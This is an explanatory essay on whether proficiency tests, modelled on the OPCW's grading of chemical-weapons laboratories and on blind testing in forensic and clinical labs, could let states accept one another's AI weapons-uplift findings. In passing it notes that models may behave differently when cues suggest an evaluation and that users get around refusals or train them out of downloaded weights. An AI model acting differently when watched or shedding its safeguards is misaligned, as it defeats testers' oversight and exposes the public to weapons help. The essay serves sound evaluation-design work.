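# Proficiency testing of national laboratories as a basis for recognizing AI weapons-uplift findings

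## What is a proficiency test, and why might one be needed for AI weapons-risk testers?

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades each one's answers against criteria fixed in advance. The organiser usually knows what the samples contain, but the laboratories do not. These tests are routine for laboratories that analyse drinking water and for those that analyse suspected chemical weapons for the OPCW, the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities have no equivalent test.

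Suppose states A and B both ban AI models that help people build weapons, and a company wants to sell the same model in both. State A's tester examines the model and reports that it gives no such help. State B must then accept the report, repeat the tests, or reject the report. Accepting it requires no further testing but is risky, because A's tester may have been careless. Repeating the tests takes weapons specialists, computing time and the developer's cooperation, and a small state may lack all of them. Rejecting the report leaves B with no finding and gives A a reason to ignore B's reports in the future.

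Weapons uplift is the added ability an AI model gives a person to make or use a weapon, compared with what that person could do without the model. A weapons-uplift finding is a tester's stated conclusion on whether, or how much, a given model provides uplift. National testers are the laboratories or institutes that evaluate models on a government's behalf. A wants B to recognize its finding, which means accepting it without repeating the work.

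B can judge A's report on its merits only if the report shows how A reached its result, and in weapons work much of this has to stay secret. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency in evaluation but would still withhold question sets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with what testers learn about getting past a model's defences. It also reports that government testers agree that an evaluation should in principle be repeatable. Without the questions, B cannot repeat much of A's evaluation. In proficiency testing, B instead tests A on material made for the purpose, and then relies on A's reports even though it cannot fully check them.

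### What "no uplift" can mean

Ten governments' institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), and completed their first common guidance on testing in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a human uplift study as one that measures whether an AI system meaningfully improves a user's ability to do a task, compared with a status quo such as an internet search. Uplift therefore depends on the user and the alternative as well as the model. For example, a trained chemist may gain nothing from answers that would help a novice a great deal.

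Most testing is less direct. In an automated evaluation, the tester gives the model questions or tasks, and software, often another language model, grades the replies. The July guidance, the members' first agreed method, covers only this kind of test. It leaves out human uplift studies, which a weapons-uplift finding would most directly need, as well as adversarial tests of a model's defences and assessments by subject experts. The Network may take these up later.

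A model's capability is what it can do, and its safeguards are measures, such as refusals and filters, that stop it from giving harmful help it could otherwise give. Suppose tester A tests the model as the company sells it, and it refuses every question about nerve agents. Tester B gets a version with the safeguards switched off, and it answers most of them. A reports no uplift and B reports a good deal. Neither has made a mistake, because A measured the model with its safeguards and B measured the underlying capability. The difference matters because users find ways around refusals, and anyone who can download a model's weights can try to train the refusals away while keeping the capability. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and document any attempt to bypass them.

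Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter rule in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on private AI evaluators in the United States. They argue that a finding should cover one version of a system in one defined setting, and should not transfer automatically to another jurisdiction or user population. Taken literally, this would rule out automatic recognition between states. The rule seems about right for findings about safeguards, which a developer can vary from product to product, but too strict for findings about capability, since the same model is equally capable at chemistry in any country.

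Switching off a model's safeguards is not enough to reveal what it can do. Testers also need elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get the model to show its full ability. They reword instructions, allow more reasoning or more attempts, and watch what changes. Too little elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is. Tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score can make the result look better than it would on new questions. As a starting point, NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final run, unseen until then.

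Weak elicitation is the more worrying fault for a state that bans weapons uplift, because a tester who has not tried hard enough can still report "no uplift" in good faith. It is also at least partly a fault of skill, which proficiency tests measure.

### Comparing laboratories and judging them

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC 17043:2023, the international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests. ILAC (2024), the global association for laboratory accreditation, quotes them in its proficiency testing policy. An interlaboratory comparison consists of "measurements or tests on the same or similar items by two or more laboratories", under conditions set beforehand. If every participant examines the same item, which for AI testers would be a single model, the exercise is a round-robin. Proficiency testing is the "evaluation of participant performance against pre-established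 criteria by means of interlaboratory comparisons". An interlaboratory comparison is therefore a proficiency test only if someone grades the participants.

Finland's environment institute, Syke, runs both. Its 2026 programme, listed in *Proficiency tests and interlaboratory comparisons*, includes a round in which laboratories measure fluoride, nitrate, iron and thirteen other quantities in drinking water, and a round on metals in water and sludge.

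A comparison and a proficiency test can lead to very different conclusions from the same results. In an invented example, an organiser prepares water with 10 micrograms of lead per litre and decides in advance to pass any result within 1.5 micrograms of that figure. Five laboratories report 13.0, 13.1, 12.9, 13.2 and 10.2. A comparison would show four laboratories in close agreement and one outlier, but in a proficiency test only the outlier passes, because it was right. The other four perhaps shared a contaminated reagent. The figure of 10 is called the assigned value, which the organiser treats as correct when scoring participants. A careful organiser would also send a blank, in this case water with no lead, to catch laboratories that report lead even when there is none.

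If the five laboratories were instead five national testers, and all of them examined the same model and reported no weapons uplift, their agreement would not show whether the model was harmless or they had all used the same weak prompts. The joint exercises that the Network has run so far are comparisons that do not grade the participants.

According to ILAC's policy, some comparisons between laboratories assume that the participants are competent and are not meant to assess their performance. Citing such a comparison as proof of competence would be circular. ILAC wants accredited laboratories to use ungraded comparisons only when a proficiency test is unavailable or unsuitable.

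The ISO definition requires criteria set beforehand, but it does not require anyone to know the true value. When laboratories are tested on measuring lead in water, the organiser knows the true amount because they added it. But a committee could set a pass mark for measuring weapons uplift without anyone knowing how much uplift the model gives.

Laboratories also use two terms to describe the spread of results. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories do it. In the lead example, reproducibility among the four failing laboratories was excellent, so agreement between laboratories is limited evidence that their results are correct.

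Accreditation is an authorised body's formal confirmation that a laboratory is competent to perform a stated list of tasks, called its scope. Proficiency tests supply part of the evidence. ILAC requires laboratories to take part in them, or in other comparisons, where a suitable one is available and the laboratory's own risk assessment calls for it. Agreements among accreditation bodies help accredited laboratories' test results gain acceptance in other countries. Under its own arrangement, the OPCW sends real samples only to laboratories it has approved for the purpose, called designated laboratories.

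### Hidden answers and hidden tests

A proficiency test can be "blind" in two senses. In most proficiency tests, the laboratories know they are being tested but do not know the correct answer. In a hidden test, the organiser places the test item in the laboratory's ordinary workload so that the laboratory does not know it is being tested.

Hidden tests are harder to arrange than announced ones but more informative. A laboratory that knows when it is being tested can assign its best people and check everything twice, so its result will reflect its best work more than its usual work. Kalkar and colleagues recommend hidden tests for AI evaluators where feasible, on the model of forensic laboratories, because they help show whether proficiency carries over into everyday work. Hiding a test from a national institute may be very difficult, because an institute that examines a handful of important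 models a year, each supplied by a developer it knows, would probably notice an extra one.

AI testing also examines the model, which may behave differently when cues in its input suggest an evaluation, according to NAAIMES. Testers therefore have reason to hide the test from the model too. Developers may also train on test questions that leak. NIST, the US standards agency, guards against this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme with a July 2026 start date that runs volunteered models on blind data in a closed environment. A proficiency test would instead examine the people who test models.

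### Who tests for governments

The Network's ten members are the obvious first candidates. They are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya and the European Union. Their institutes include AISI in the UK, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, the EU's AI Office, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and AI safety institutes in Canada, Singapore and Kenya. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took its present name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

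China is not a member of the Network, but it has its own testing plans. In May 2026 its national computer emergency response team announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of several agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). Cybersecurity testing is quite different from testing for weapons uplift, but the announcement is a reminder that the findings hardest to accept may come from outside the Network.

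Membership of the Network is weak evidence of testing ability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published record of the Network's three joint exercises to code what each of the ten institutes did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and the UK led, Kenyan researchers built new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and labelled it, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. The record does not show Kenya running any models, but the paper notes that this does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. A proficiency test could help to establish this where a co-author's credit on a joint report cannot, which may be the best argument for one from a smaller state's point of view.

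### The position in late 2026

No proficiency test for AI evaluators appears to exist as of early December 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues listed proficiency testing among the things the field still lacks, along with evaluation curricula, credentials and professional codes of conduct. Allied governments might run something similar in secret, but there is no published evidence of it.

Some existing proficiency tests are related to AI weapons-risk testing but do not cover it. EPTIS, an international database of proficiency tests, lists a scheme that Korea Conformity Laboratories started in 2026, with 15 participants and accreditation under ISO/IEC 17043. That scheme tests how well participants measure data quality, which is very different from questioning a model about nerve agents.

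Accreditation of AI testers has moved faster than proficiency testing. Singapore announced a scheme for commercial AI testing firms on 18 May 2026, partly because there was no clear definition of a qualified firm, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover a firm's testing services, track record, finances, operations and business scope, but include no interlaboratory test. Accreditation lasts 12 months. In August the security body CREST launched an accreditation that assesses the expertise, staff competence and methods of companies that security-test AI systems, as Tarre reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026). A broader programme for auditors of leading AI companies, with tiered certificates, remains a proposal in *Frontier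 AI Auditing* (2026).

Lawmakers have begun to rely on evaluators whose competence nobody can yet test. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, and a US federal discussion draft would have CAISI license private evaluators of the most advanced models, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. That draft would leave open who vouches for CAISI, the national tester.

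Kalkar and colleagues want accredited organisers to run proficiency tests for evaluators in line with ISO/IEC 17043. They also warn that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that cannot support the claim being made. A national tester might therefore pass every proficiency test and still be wrong about weapons uplift, if the tests and the real assessments have the same flaw. Could proficiency tests show which national testers produce weapons-uplift findings that other states can safely accept? And when two testers disagree about the same model, would that show that one laboratory is weak, or that nobody yet knows how to measure what they are testing?

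## How does the OPCW test the laboratories it relies on?

States that distrust one another already rely on each other's laboratories to detect chemical weapons. The designated laboratories of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are national laboratories, many of them military. They analyse samples that may come from a chemical plant, a storage depot or the site of an alleged attack, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

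Any laboratory in a member state can seek designation. It needs accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents and related compounds, and it has to keep doing well in the OPCW's proficiency tests. The OPCW publishes each laboratory's test results by name but keeps secret which laboratories work on each case. A government can therefore see how well a rival's laboratory performs without learning who analysed the samples from an attack.

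### One test from start to finish

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, run two environmental tests a year, starting in April and October. Usually one designated laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the participants' reports. The OPCW helps decide the contents of a test. In 2004, the US laboratory preparing the 16th test agreed the scenario, the added chemicals and the background chemicals with the OPCW beforehand, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Results of LLNL's Participation in the 16th OPCW Proficiency Test*. Dstl, the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, spent months preparing the 56th test, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

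Each test has a fictional scenario and samples that are hard to analyse. In the 48th test, in October 2020, participants received three samples of hand sanitizer and three of body oil, supposedly from two poisoning victims. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, a republished Livermore article, explains that glycerin in the sanitizer and oleic acid in the oil interfered with the analysis, partly because such substances can behave much like the chemicals the laboratories were looking for. The OPCW calls those target chemicals spiking chemicals, and they are usually ingredients or breakdown products of chemical weapons. The preparer's record of what it added is used as the assigned value.

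The basic rules are in the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a decision of the member states numbered C-I/DEC.62. They are written for samples in which the added chemicals are present at 1 to 10 parts per million or more. The Secretariat tells participants the purpose of the test and the scenario behind the samples, as it would in a real case. It does not give them a list of chemicals to choose from, and the range of substances relevant to the Convention is practically endless, so a laboratory cannot do well by guessing.

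A laboratory has 15 calendar days from the day the samples arrive to analyse them and submit its report. It should base each identification on at least two analytical techniques that agree. For example, it might combine gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate a mixture and then weigh the fragments of its molecules, with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure from how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. Under the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), two types of mass spectrometer, each attached to a gas chromatograph, do not count as two techniques, probably because both could give the same wrong result.

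Participants also receive blanks, such as the same sanitizer without the spiking chemicals. They know which samples are blanks and use them for comparison. If a chemical turns up at similar levels in the sample and the blank, it is probably part of the background or a contaminant, and the laboratory should not treat it as a spiking chemical. The laboratory's report must describe how it prepared the samples and include data supporting every step from the sample to each chemical it names.

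The evaluating laboratory then receives the reports with codes in place of names. Under the 1998 procedure, participants write in English and remove anything that might identify them. The evaluator may not take part in the same test, but it must analyse the samples itself, and it knows what the preparer put in them. Until 1998 it could ask a participant, through the Secretariat, for missing information. The revised procedure ended this, and evaluators now ignore anything outside the original report, including late corrections. The OPCW has updated its working instructions many times since, most recently in April 2025 for the tests described below.

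The Secretariat also checks whether the test samples were uniform, whether the chemicals were at the agreed concentration, and whether any decay was acceptable. These checks matter because an organiser who knows the right answer can still send out a bad sample. In the 54th test, the organisers withdrew one of the seven spiking chemicals and scored participants on the other six (OPCW, 2024).

Participants see a preliminary evaluation, discuss it with the Secretariat at a meeting, and have two weeks to comment and say whether they accept their result. The OPCW then sends all member states a table with each laboratory's name, grade and errors. The whole process takes about five months.

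### How points become grades

Under C-I/DEC.62, a laboratory gains a point for each correct identification and loses one for each spiking chemical it misses. If a spiking chemical has decayed completely, the laboratory earns the point by identifying what it turned into. Reporting an impurity that came in with a spiking chemical counts as correct but earns no points. A laboratory that reports a false positive, meaning a chemical that is not in the sample and could not have formed there, fails the test outright.

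The OPCW reports each laboratory's result as a letter grade. In its results for the 56th test, the OPCW (2025) gives an A to laboratories that identified every spiking chemical with sufficient data and a B to those that identified all but one. A laboratory gets a C if it identified more chemicals than it missed, and a D if it identified fewer than half. An F means the laboratory reported a false positive, and an F with an asterisk means it submitted its report late. On a test with seven chemicals, an A is worth 7 points, a B is worth 5, a C is any lower total above zero, and a D is any total below zero.

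A false positive can lower a laboratory's grade more than missing most of the chemicals. In the 57th test, which ran from April to August 2025, Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, which would have earned it a B. But it also reported a sulfonic acid that the evaluators classed as a false positive, so it got an F (OPCW, 2025). Malaysia's defence research laboratory identified only one of the seven chemicals in the same test and got a D.

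This severity makes sense for chemical weapons, because a false positive in a real case could support an accusation that a state had used a banned weapon. AI testing might have to penalize false negatives more heavily than false positives, because a mistaken report of "no uplift" is more dangerous to a state that relies on a foreign tester than a false alarm, although a false alarm could keep a harmless product off the market.

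The tests are qualitative, so participants have to say what is in a sample but not how much. They may report quantities but earn no points for them. According to C-I/DEC.62, numerical criteria do not suit the tests because designated laboratories' analysis is also mainly qualitative. For the Convention, the presence of a chemical usually matters more than the amount. A nerve agent's breakdown product on a victim's clothes, for example, needs an explanation at almost any concentration. Weapons uplift is harder to reduce to a yes or no, since most capable models probably give some people a little help. A test modeled on the OPCW's could show whether AI testers notice a dangerous ability, but not whether they can measure how much it helps.

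### The 58th test

The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the reports. The samples contained seven spiking chemicals. All 25 regular participants reported on time, and twelve got As, eight Bs, three Cs and two Ds (OPCW, 2026).

Hungary's military laboratory got one of the Ds even though it reported all seven chemicals. The evaluators found its data insufficient for every chemical, so none counted and it got the same points as a laboratory that had found nothing.

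Hungary was an extreme case of a common problem. Laboratories in the 58th test had much more trouble proving what they had found than finding it. The 25 participants could have earned credit for 175 correct identifications in total, but they lost 28. In 23 of those cases, the laboratory named the right chemical without enough data to support it, and in the other five it did not report the chemical. Seven of the eight laboratories with Bs had reported all seven chemicals.

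It is reasonable to fail a laboratory that is right but cannot show why, because a government that receives an unwelcome finding from a foreign laboratory will want to see the proof. A national AI tester could fail in the same way if it correctly reported that a model gave no uplift but kept no proper record of how hard it had tried to elicit dangerous answers.

Laboratories can learn to document their work better. Nigeria's food and drug agency reported all six chemicals in the 54th test but scored none of them. It then scored one out of eight in the 56th, five out of seven in the 57th and six out of seven in the 58th. A Turkish research centre also went from none out of six in the 54th test to six out of seven in the 58th. Both named most of the chemicals from the start, so most of their improvement came from better evidence.

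The 56th test went wrong for a different reason. Of the 23 regular participants that reported on time, 16 failed to report one particular chemical, labelled G in the results. The seven that reported it were in China, India, Pakistan, Poland, Russia and Sweden. As in the invented lead example, the majority was wrong, and the organisers knew this because they had put chemical G in the sample.

Grades also vary widely between tests, as earlier results from the OPCW (2023) help show. The table omits the As that assisting laboratories receive for their help, and its last column includes late reports.

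| Test | Samples prepared by | Reports evaluated by | Regular participants | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd (2022–23) | OPCW Laboratory | United States | 24 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 54th (2023–24) | India | Netherlands | 27 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 56th (2024–25) | United Kingdom | Brazil | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 57th (2025) | Finland | United States | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
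| 58th (2025–26) | South Korea | Spain | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The share of regular participants that earned an A fell from 59 per cent in the 54th test to 12 per cent in the 57th, then rose to 48 per cent in the 58th. This is partly because many of the strongest laboratories skipped the 57th. But of the 11 laboratories that were regular participants in both the 57th and the 58th, nine improved and none did worse. They may have learned from their mistakes, or the 58th test may have been easier. The grades alone cannot separate these explanations, so an A in one test does not necessarily represent the same skill as an A in another.

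### Keeping and losing designation

To be designated, a laboratory must have taken at least three of the last five tests, and its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. The OPCW had already set out this combination of grades in 1998. If each test has seven chemicals, a laboratory can fall short on only one of 21 identifications over three tests. A newcomer that takes every test needs about a year and a half to qualify, from its first samples to its third set of results.

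Designated laboratories must be tested at least once per calendar year, except those that have analysed real samples. A laboratory that performs badly may be suspended, in which case it keeps its designation but receives no real samples, or it may lose its designation. The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) gives more detailed rules for a separate biomedical scheme, and these follow the environmental guidelines. Under the biomedical rules, a laboratory is suspended if it gets a single C or D, or two Bs in a row. It loses its designation if it reports a false positive, loses its accreditation or skips a year's test.

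Any participant with a false positive, a missed chemical or insufficient data must send the Secretariat a report on the cause and the remedy before it can enter another test. After the 58th test, 13 of the 25 regular participants had to send one. If the remedy does not work, the Director-General can reconsider the laboratory's certification.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 states as of March 2026. The suspended laboratories appear to be one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, because no others on the list have received a C or a D since 2023. The Japanese laboratory received an A, two Cs and a B in that period, so it would need As in its next two tests to meet the standard again. Algeria's laboratory is not on the list.

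In September 2023 the OPCW (2023) counted 26 designated laboratories in 21 states, with one suspended. The list has since grown by three, but 25 laboratories could receive real samples on both dates. The list may have changed again after the 59th test, which was due to finish in the summer of 2026. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* has no newer status list among its entries from mid-September to early November 2026.

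### Rivals on one scale

Laboratories from Russia, China, Iran and the United States all got As in the 58th test. In the 54th, the American laboratory at Livermore and the British laboratory at Porton Down both missed benzilic acid and got Bs, while the Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories got As.

Laboratories from rival countries also evaluate each other's work. A laboratory at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences evaluated the reports in the 48th test, in which Livermore earned an A. Livermore evaluated the 52nd test, during the first winter of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two Russian laboratories, two Chinese laboratories and an Iranian one earned As. In the OPCW's (2025) tentative schedule for 2026, a Chinese laboratory was to evaluate the 59th test and Livermore the 60th. For that year's biomedical test, Porton Down was to prepare the samples and the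 Chinese academy was to evaluate the results.

The main reason a laboratory can be trusted to evaluate its rivals is probably that the sample's contents are known. An evaluator cannot easily deny that a rival found thiodiglycol when the preparer's record shows that it was in the sample. The evaluator has more freedom to judge whether the supporting data are sufficient, which is where participants lost most of their points in the 58th test. The codes that replace laboratories' names make that freedom harder to abuse, although a specialist might still recognise a laboratory by its instruments or habits. Participants can also object to their evaluation, and the Secretariat, not the evaluator, is responsible for the final result.

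Assisting laboratories receive an A if they do the job properly, which counts towards their designation. Three of Livermore's As in the 11 years to 2020 were for evaluating other laboratories' reports. An evaluating laboratory needs expertise and has to analyse the samples, but it already knows what is in them, so this kind of A is weaker evidence that it can identify an unknown chemical in 15 days. In the biomedical scheme, a laboratory can use such a grade for only one of its last two tests.

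### New laboratories and new kinds of sample

A laboratory usually takes an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test, before it enters a proficiency test. The OPCW also pairs newer laboratories with experienced ones, which train the newer laboratories' staff. A laboratory can take a proficiency test on a trial basis, in which case the OPCW publishes how many chemicals the laboratory identified but does not grade it.

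Five laboratories did this in the 58th test. Kenya's government chemist reported four chemicals and scored three, while Tanzania's reported six and scored none. The other three, one in Morocco and two in Poland, scored all seven. One of the Polish laboratories was on the designated list and had received a C in its previous test, but it received no new grade for its perfect trial result.

The biomedical scheme began in 2016 and covers samples from people and animals, which can be important evidence in investigations of alleged attacks. Analyzing these samples requires more sensitive instruments and experience with biological material. Designation under one scheme has no effect on designation under the other. The OPCW runs one biomedical test a year, and for designation a laboratory needs two As, or an A and a B, in its last two tests. The tenth test ran from February to August 2025 (OPCW,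 2025). Laboratories that collude or falsify results fail and lose their designation, as they would for a false positive. The OPCW supplies the samples for free, but participants or their governments pay for the analysis.

Tests for toxins made by living things have taken longer to develop. The OPCW ran seven exercises and a trial proficiency test on these toxins between 2016 and 2024. A second trial, on ricin, ended in March 2026, and the OPCW (2026) describes it as a step towards an official test. Participation was voluntary and did not affect any laboratory's designation. After ten years the OPCW still had no official test for toxins, although it had started with two working schemes and a network of expert laboratories, which is much more than the organisers of a proficiency test for AI evaluators would have.

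### Letting real work count

Until 2016, designated laboratories had to take proficiency tests even when analysing real samples left them less time to do so. The member states relaxed this rule in the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015). The Secretariat can now award a laboratory that analyses real samples satisfactorily an A in the next proficiency test. The samples must have taken at least as much work as a normal test, and the analysis and report must meet the same general standard.

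In most real cases nobody can be certain of the right answer, so the Secretariat also sends control samples, to which it has added known chemicals. A laboratory must identify those chemicals correctly to earn the A. In the biomedical scheme, a laboratory that gets the control samples wrong loses its designation. One control sample became the subject of a public dispute after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018.

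## Do good test grades mean that findings in real cases will be right and accepted?

An OPCW grade records how well a laboratory analysed samples that it knew were a test. Governments want to know how well it would analyse samples from an actual attack, which is hard to check because nobody has a record of what the attacker used. Clinical, environmental and forensic laboratories offer better evidence because they handle so much routine work that an organiser can hide test samples among the real ones and compare the results with those from declared tests.

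### Samples disguised as ordinary work

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) directly compared how laboratories performed when they knew they were being tested and when they did not. Up to 42 certified laboratories analysed blood that two American state laboratories had prepared for proficiency tests. They received the same blood both openly, as a test, and disguised as samples from ordinary patients. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms of lead per decilitre of the target or within 10 per cent of it, whichever was greater. On the declared samples, 4.5 per cent of results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7 per cent on the disguised samples.

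Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60 per cent of laboratories make a special effort on declared samples, but that most of the differences would not matter clinically. For a government deciding which laboratories to trust, it is more worrying that seven of 22 laboratories in the study's first phase passed on the declared samples but fell below the 80 per cent pass mark on the disguised ones.

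The US Environmental Protection Agency ran a smaller pilot, described in its *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001). Over three rounds, twelve customers of lead-testing laboratories hid spiked dust wipes and paint chips among their own samples. The spiked samples came from the same batches as those in a declared round, in which all the laboratories had reported acceptable results. When the samples were hidden, 29 results, about 11 per cent, fell outside the limits used in the declared round. A few laboratories accounted for most of these, and three of the ten that analysed paint produced all 11 of the paint results outside the limits.

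The pilot's comparison was not perfectly fair, because each laboratory had analysed only one sample of each type in the declared round and so had fewer chances to fail. But some of the most extreme results on disguised samples came from laboratories reporting invalid amounts, a kind of mistake that careful checking would probably catch in a declared test. Customers would have used those figures to make decisions about lead contamination.

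The US Centers for Disease Control had already found a similar problem by sending disguised samples to clinical laboratories through the normal routes for patients' specimens. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, report that laboratories that did well on mailed tests did not necessarily do well on routine specimens.

Declared tests can also give too favourable a picture of a whole field. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that drug-screening laboratories in one American programme usually scored 90 to 95 per cent on them, but participation was voluntary and only about half of the country's laboratories had enrolled in any programme. Organisers can disguise blanks (samples containing no drug) as well as spiked samples. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a pilot in which 50 volunteer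 laboratories received both blanks and spiked samples, some openly and some in disguise. A disguised blank is probably a better check on false positives than a declared one, since a laboratory that knows it is being tested has good reason to double-check before reporting a drug.

A laboratory can raise its score on a declared test in several ways without improving its routine work. For example, it may analyse the test sample several times and report the average, although it would analyse a customer's sample only once. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a paper on veterinary laboratories, describes this problem and cites anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work until the test is over.

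### Tests that are too easy

Firearms examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that their error rates are generally 1 per cent or less in tests from Collaborative Testing Services, a major American supplier. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier.

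In one of its 2023 tests, examiners compared four bullets with a bullet from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One was easy to rule out because a different type of gun had fired it. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19 per cent of the time, and about half their answers were "inconclusive". The examiners' professional association attributed the false matches to the examiners' decisions. Scurich and Albright put more weight on weaknesses in the tests and in the discipline.

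The examiners knew that this was a test, so the difference from earlier years can't be the result of disguising it. Harder items are a more likely explanation. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing undermines any claim to accuracy. A state choosing between foreign laboratories can therefore learn more from a bad grade than from a good one.

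Some forensic laboratories now also run tests disguised as real cases. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center adds invented cases to the work of six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The laboratory studied how evidence normally reaches each section so that the invented cases would look real. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that declared tests usually differ from real cases in their packaging and paperwork. The Houston programme also covers how the laboratory receives and handles evidence, which a declared test may miss.

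### How closely OPCW tests resemble real cases

The gap between performance on declared tests and on routine work is probably smaller for chemical weapons laboratories than for clinical ones. According to Forensic Magazine, about twenty Livermore scientists start preparing their instruments as an OPCW test approaches, then spend two weeks of long days on it. Samples from an alleged chemical attack would surely get as much attention, although they might arrive with less warning. National AI testers are more like Livermore than like a hospital laboratory because they test only a handful of important models a year.

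Test samples used to be less realistic. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes an older format in which they came in pairs, one labelled as the sample and the other as the blank. Real samples came in sets of three unidentified containers, which held the authentic sample, a blank, and a control sample. Livermore ran its own practice test in the more realistic format.

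The OPCW has changed the test format since its 1998 procedure, which used labelled blanks. By about 2018, participants were receiving two sets of three unidentified samples, each set with a blank, a control and an "authentic" sample, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *FSC earns 8th straight A in OPCW tests*. *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024) lists the same three kinds of sample. The three hand sanitizers and three body oils in the 48th test also fit this format.

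A laboratory that knows which container is the blank can treat anything in the other one as suspicious. Without labels, it has to work out which chemicals belong to the background, as it would in a real case. The tests are still declared, but they now include more of the actual job.

### The control sample in the Salisbury case

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent left Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia critically ill in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. British scientists identified the nerve agent as a Novichok, one of a group the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain also asked the OPCW for technical assistance.

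An OPCW team collected samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them. Two established that the people in hospital had been exposed to a toxic chemical, and the other two found the chemical in environmental samples, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). On 12 April the OPCW published a summary that confirmed Britain's findings on the chemical's identity but did not name the chemical.

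Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that he had confidential results from the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. He claimed that Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating drug that the US Army had studied as a weapon, and its precursors, the ingredients for making it. Lavrov said that NATO countries had stocked BZ and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. DW reported that he acknowledged Spiez had also found A-234, a Novichok agent, but called this strange because A-234 evaporates quickly and the OPCW had taken its samples long after the attack. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, Russia asked the OPCW why its report had left out the Swiss results.

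The OPCW answered on 18 April. Its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council, a body of member states, that 3Q, a BZ precursor, was in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two designated laboratories had reported finding it. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Üzümcü also said that 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, in which the laboratories had identified only the chemical used in the attack.

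A control sample is a small proficiency test inside a real case. If a laboratory misses the chemical that the OPCW put in it, the laboratory's other results from the same batch become doubtful. By the OPCW's account, both laboratories passed. The finding that Lavrov presented as a suppressed discovery was evidence that the laboratories were testing correctly.

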